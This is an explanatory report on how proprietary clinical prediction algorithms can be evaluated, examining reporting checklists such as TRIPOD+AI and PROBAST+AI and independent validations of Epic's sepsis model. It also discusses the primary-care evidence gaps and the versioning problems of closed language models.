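By April 2026, Crossref, a database of scholarly publications, listed 183 citations of the JAMIA paper, but a citation does not always mean support for the paper's main argument. An article in *Applied Clinical Informatics*, for instance, cites the JAMIA paper for the point that a model built on past records does not by itself show clinical usefulness. A company with a secret algorithm could accept this point about evidence. No direct rebuttal of the JAMIA paper has been found.

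Its influence on journals is easier to trace through TRIPOD, a checklist for papers on prediction models. Collins led the original version, which 11 journals published in January 2015. It already included an item on presenting the full model, with all the regression coefficients and the intercept, so this demand is older than the JAMIA article. In his lecture, Collins cites a review of 228 articles on models for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, in which 70% did not report the model. Another study compared papers from before and after TRIPOD and found no discernible improvement in reporting overall, although the share that assessed calibration rose from 21% to 87%. The study was small and its later papers were only from 2016 and 2017, but it suggests that a checklist alone will not get authors to publish their models.

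In *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024), Collins, Moons and colleagues, including Van Calster, updated the checklist to cover machine learning. They ask researchers to give enough detail for other people to obtain predictions and test the model, and accept a formula, code or an interface to the software. They also ask for the results of any model updating and any analysis of how performance varies between places. The JAMIA article lists these same uses for a public algorithm.

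The checklist does not require the algorithm to be public, however. It requires authors to state any restrictions on access, and gives "proprietary" as an example. A company can therefore publish a paper on a secret algorithm and comply with this item by saying that the algorithm is secret. This disclosure helps readers, but requiring it is much weaker than calling the secrecy unethical. A reporting checklist may not be able to go further, since its purpose is to make papers complete, and a journal that wanted to refuse such papers would need its own rule.

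*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of completed studies. Van Calster, Wynants and Collins helped write it. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, grouped under participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. For evaluations, the main concern is the risk of bias, which is systematic error that makes a model look better or worse than it is. Secrecy can count against a model indirectly, because assessors often have to rate this risk as "unclear" when a paper leaves out too much.

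PROBAST+AI does not include public availability among its four headings. Its intended users include guideline writers, and a guideline panel could use it to examine a secret algorithm, find that the evaluation was sound, and recommend the algorithm. The JAMIA article's rule would require the panel to reject that algorithm however good the evidence was. Neither PROBAST+AI nor TRIPOD+AI adopts that rule or sets conditions for research grants.

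## What independent tests of commercial algorithms have found

In sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection damages the patient's organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell at first whether a patient has sepsis, so many American hospitals use software that warns them. One of the most common tools is the Epic Sepsis Model, a proprietary algorithm from Epic Systems, the largest American maker of hospital record software. Independent researchers have tested it repeatedly, so it is a good check on the JAMIA article's claim that nobody can assess a hidden algorithm.

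### The Michigan study

Epic built the first version of its sepsis prediction model from about 405,000 patient encounters and released it in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, like the invented formula for heart attacks, and gives each patient a regularly updated score between 0 and 100. By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

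One of these customers was Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Karandeep Singh, who chaired a committee there that oversaw machine learning, became curious about companies that disclosed little about how well their tools worked, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. He and his colleagues compared the scores from 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019 with what happened to the patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

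Michigan Medicine's alert threshold was a score of 6. The score reached 6 in 6,971 hospitalizations, and the patient had sepsis in 843 of them. The other 6,128 alerts were false, so the positive predictive value was 12%, and staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity (the share of cases it caught) was 33%.

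An alert is most useful when doctors have not yet acted. In 183 of the 843 cases that the model caught, the patient had not received antibiotics on time. Those 183 are 7% of all patients with sepsis, though some accounts, including Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, describe them as 7% of the patients whose antibiotics were late. Of the 1,709 patients that the model missed, 60% got antibiotics on time and about 680 did not. Antibiotics were therefore late in roughly 870 cases, and the model flagged 21% of them. Since it flagged 18% of all hospitalizations, it did little better on these patients than random alerts at the same rate would have.

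The researchers also found poor calibration. A hospital that uses the score only to trigger alerts can partly compensate by choosing its own threshold, but changing the threshold cannot correct a poor ranking of patients.

### Epic's reply and the definition of sepsis

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

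The argument about the threshold is weak. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine used 6 for its real alerts. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. Epic also cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4 percent reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. Prisma sent alerts at a score of 5, a lower threshold than Michigan's. The study compared patients before and after the alerts began, so other changes in care could explain some of the reduction.

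The disagreement about what counts as sepsis is more serious. As Singh explained in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

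A sepsis model can look much better than it is if a study counts alerts that come after a doctor already suspects sepsis. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. Antibiotics are one of the model's inputs, so the score rises and triggers an alert at 12:15. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at one o'clock, the study may count the alert as an early success.

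Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine. The AUC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when they also excluded scores from after the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture.

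Part of that last drop occurred because hospitals know less about patients early in their stay. To estimate how much, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a smaller drop than Epic's model had. This supports their view that Epic's model relied partly on doctors' suspicions.

### Other hospitals and other Epic tools

The model's performance also varied between hospitals. A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals found that it did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

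The number of alerts also changed over time. IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts rose sharply across the 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though they had fewer patients. A hospital that had chosen its alert threshold in 2019 to match what its staff could handle could have had far too many alerts by the spring of 2020.

Researchers at Northwell Health later combined 22 external validations of Epic's predictive tools, covering 2.3 million patients. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, 0.70 for a readmission model and 0.79 for a model that predicts deterioration on the ward, the best of the five tools. The averages were consistently lower than Epic's own figures. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models,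 and pointed to newer results for its current sepsis model.

### The second version

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of a single regression formula, and hospitals can train it on their own records. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported, from company documents, that Epic had also adopted a more commonly accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders. These changes address the main criticisms from Michigan.

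Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 in 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Each system had tuned the model to its own patients. To compare the systems, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold | Positive predictive value |
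|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The model had its best AUC at MetroHealth in Cleveland, but a larger share of alerts were correct in Oregon, because sepsis was more common there. Per 1,000 encounters, Oregon would have about 38 correct alerts and 110 false ones, while MetroHealth would have about 11 correct and 40 false. The alert thresholds also differ, so a score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not in the other three systems.

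Version 2 is clearly better than version 1, which had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14% in the same study. Version 2's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, a test that version 1 had failed at Michigan.

These figures, however, are not directly comparable with the 0.63 from 2021. The earlier study covered hospitalized patients, whereas the new one included everyone who came to the emergency department, many of whom went home within hours. A model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis, and each such pair raises the AUC.

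Another test of version 2, at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, shows the size of this effect. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found an AUC of 0.89 across all 198,494 encounters, but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Doctors most need help with these patients, because it is harder to tell which of them will develop sepsis.

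Dutta and colleagues also applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same encounters. They found 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89 with the definition researchers use most; 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85 with the CDC's; and 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94 with one based on Medicare's quality measure. A company and its critics could therefore report quite different results for the same model and patients without either making an error.

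Another advantage of the Massachusetts test is that doctors did not see the scores. In the four-system study they did see alerts, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the definition of sepsis requires, which would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because the sepsis rate did not change after version 2 arrived and the hospitals had already been using version 1 alerts.

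Another limitation is that the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour, because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught 42% of cases there, not 60%.

### Whether the alerts help patients

None of these figures measures whether patients do better. A randomised study at MetroHealth tested this before Epic released version 2. Emergency staff saw the warnings for only some patients, and the system also notified a pharmacist. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, the study included 598 patients with sepsis. The typical wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warnings and 3.0 hours without them. Over 28 days, the median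 patient spent 24.1 days alive and out of hospital with the warnings, compared with 22.5 without. MetroHealth said Epic's AI had improved sepsis outcomes.

This is better evidence than the before-and-after study at Prisma because the warnings were assigned to patients at random. It suggests that even a model with a mediocre AUC can help if the right person sees the alert and acts on it. But the pharmacist's involvement may account for much of the benefit, and the same pharmacist might have achieved as much with a simpler warning score. The comparison also covers only patients who had sepsis, so it does not measure the harm from false alarms, such as unnecessary antibiotics or time away from other patients. There is less evidence about version 2, because Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure its effect on deaths or other outcomes.

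### What secrecy prevented

Customers could assess this hidden algorithm, contrary to the JAMIA article's claim. The Michigan team needed only the model's scores and the patients' records to measure discrimination, calibration, false alarms and the timing of alerts. The four health systems in the 2026 study could also compare two versions on the same patients, because version 1 kept running in the background after version 2 took over.

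Epic also denied that the model was secret from its customers, telling Fierce Healthcare that their administrators could see the full formula and its inputs. This helps explain how Kamran and colleagues could name antibiotics as a likely cause of the model's poor performance, which they could not have learned from the scores alone. Customers have more control over version 2 because they can train it on their own patients, although Epic still chooses the inputs and training settings.

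Without access to Epic's software, a hospital deciding whether to buy the model cannot first test it on its own past records, and researchers with good data on sepsis cannot compare it with rival models. They depend on customers to test the model and publish the results. To do that, a customer needs statisticians, time and a willingness to publish an unflattering result about a product it has paid for. Most published tests come from large academic health systems. Small hospitals use the same product but can rarely produce such a study.

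Keeping the formula secret also delayed independent testing, which is another reason to make algorithms public. The Michigan results appeared in June 2021, three years after the model's release, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. If Epic had published the formula in 2018, any research group with suitable records could have tested it before most of those hospitals adopted it.

However, hospitals may keep using a poor model despite the evidence against it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organizations were still using version 1, while 95 were using version 2.

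Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) warned in *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial on the Michigan study, that hospitals might find more complex machine-learning tools impossible to validate locally. They wanted developers of such tools either to publish details of performance, inputs and settings or to provide the code on request. Version 2 of the Epic model is more complex than version 1, but several health systems have tested it. Hospitals can still check whether a complex model fails, although its complexity makes it harder to explain why.

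### Products with little public evidence

The Epic model has attracted unusual scrutiny. *Availability of Evidence for Predictive Machine Learning Algorithms in Primary Care*, the 2024 systematic review, looked more broadly at machine-learning algorithms that family doctors or other primary care staff had used in practice or in trials. It found 43, of which 18 came from the scientific literature and 25 from databases of products cleared for sale in the United States or Europe.

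They then looked for public evidence on each one in journals, regulators' reports and manufacturers' websites, and asked the developers. They compared what they found with a Dutch guideline that covers every stage of an algorithm's development and use, from preparing the data to monitoring. They gave each requirement two points for complete evidence, one for partial evidence and zero for none, for a maximum score of 48.

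Algorithms from the literature had 45% of the evidence specified in the guideline, and those found only in the product databases had 29%. Five algorithms scored just 4 points, because the only public evidence described their purpose and the software standards they met. The descriptions of nine cleared products mentioned AI but not what kind. Across all 43 algorithms, the reviewers found 39% of the evidence they wanted on external validation, 30% on impact and 2% on monitoring.

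A product with a low score may still work well, since the company may have shown sound tests only to regulators. The gap is also partly due to the method, because an algorithm found through a journal article always has at least one article about it. Even so, a family doctor choosing among these products would often have only the company's claims to rely on. A small practice is also much less able than Michigan Medicine to run its own test.

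### Closed language models

Version 1 of Epic's model had fixed coefficients, so hospitals could still learn something about it from the Michigan results years later. Test results for closed large language models, the technology behind chatbots, may not stay relevant as long. A hospital that uses one usually sends its questions to the developer's computers. The developer can change or withdraw the model, and the hospital may have no copy of the version it tested.

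Reporting rules solve only part of this problem. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 extension of the TRIPOD checklist to language models, asks researchers to report which model and version they used. Readers can then see that a result applies to an older version, but they cannot repeat the test if the developer has withdrawn that version. *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that psychology researchers prioritise open models as well as standardise their reporting, and the argument applies equally to medicine. A hospital can keep running the exact version it tested for as long as it likes if the model's weights (its internal numbers) are public. If the model is closed, the hospital can rerun a fixed set of test cases every month to detect changes, but it cannot restore the old version if the new one does worse.
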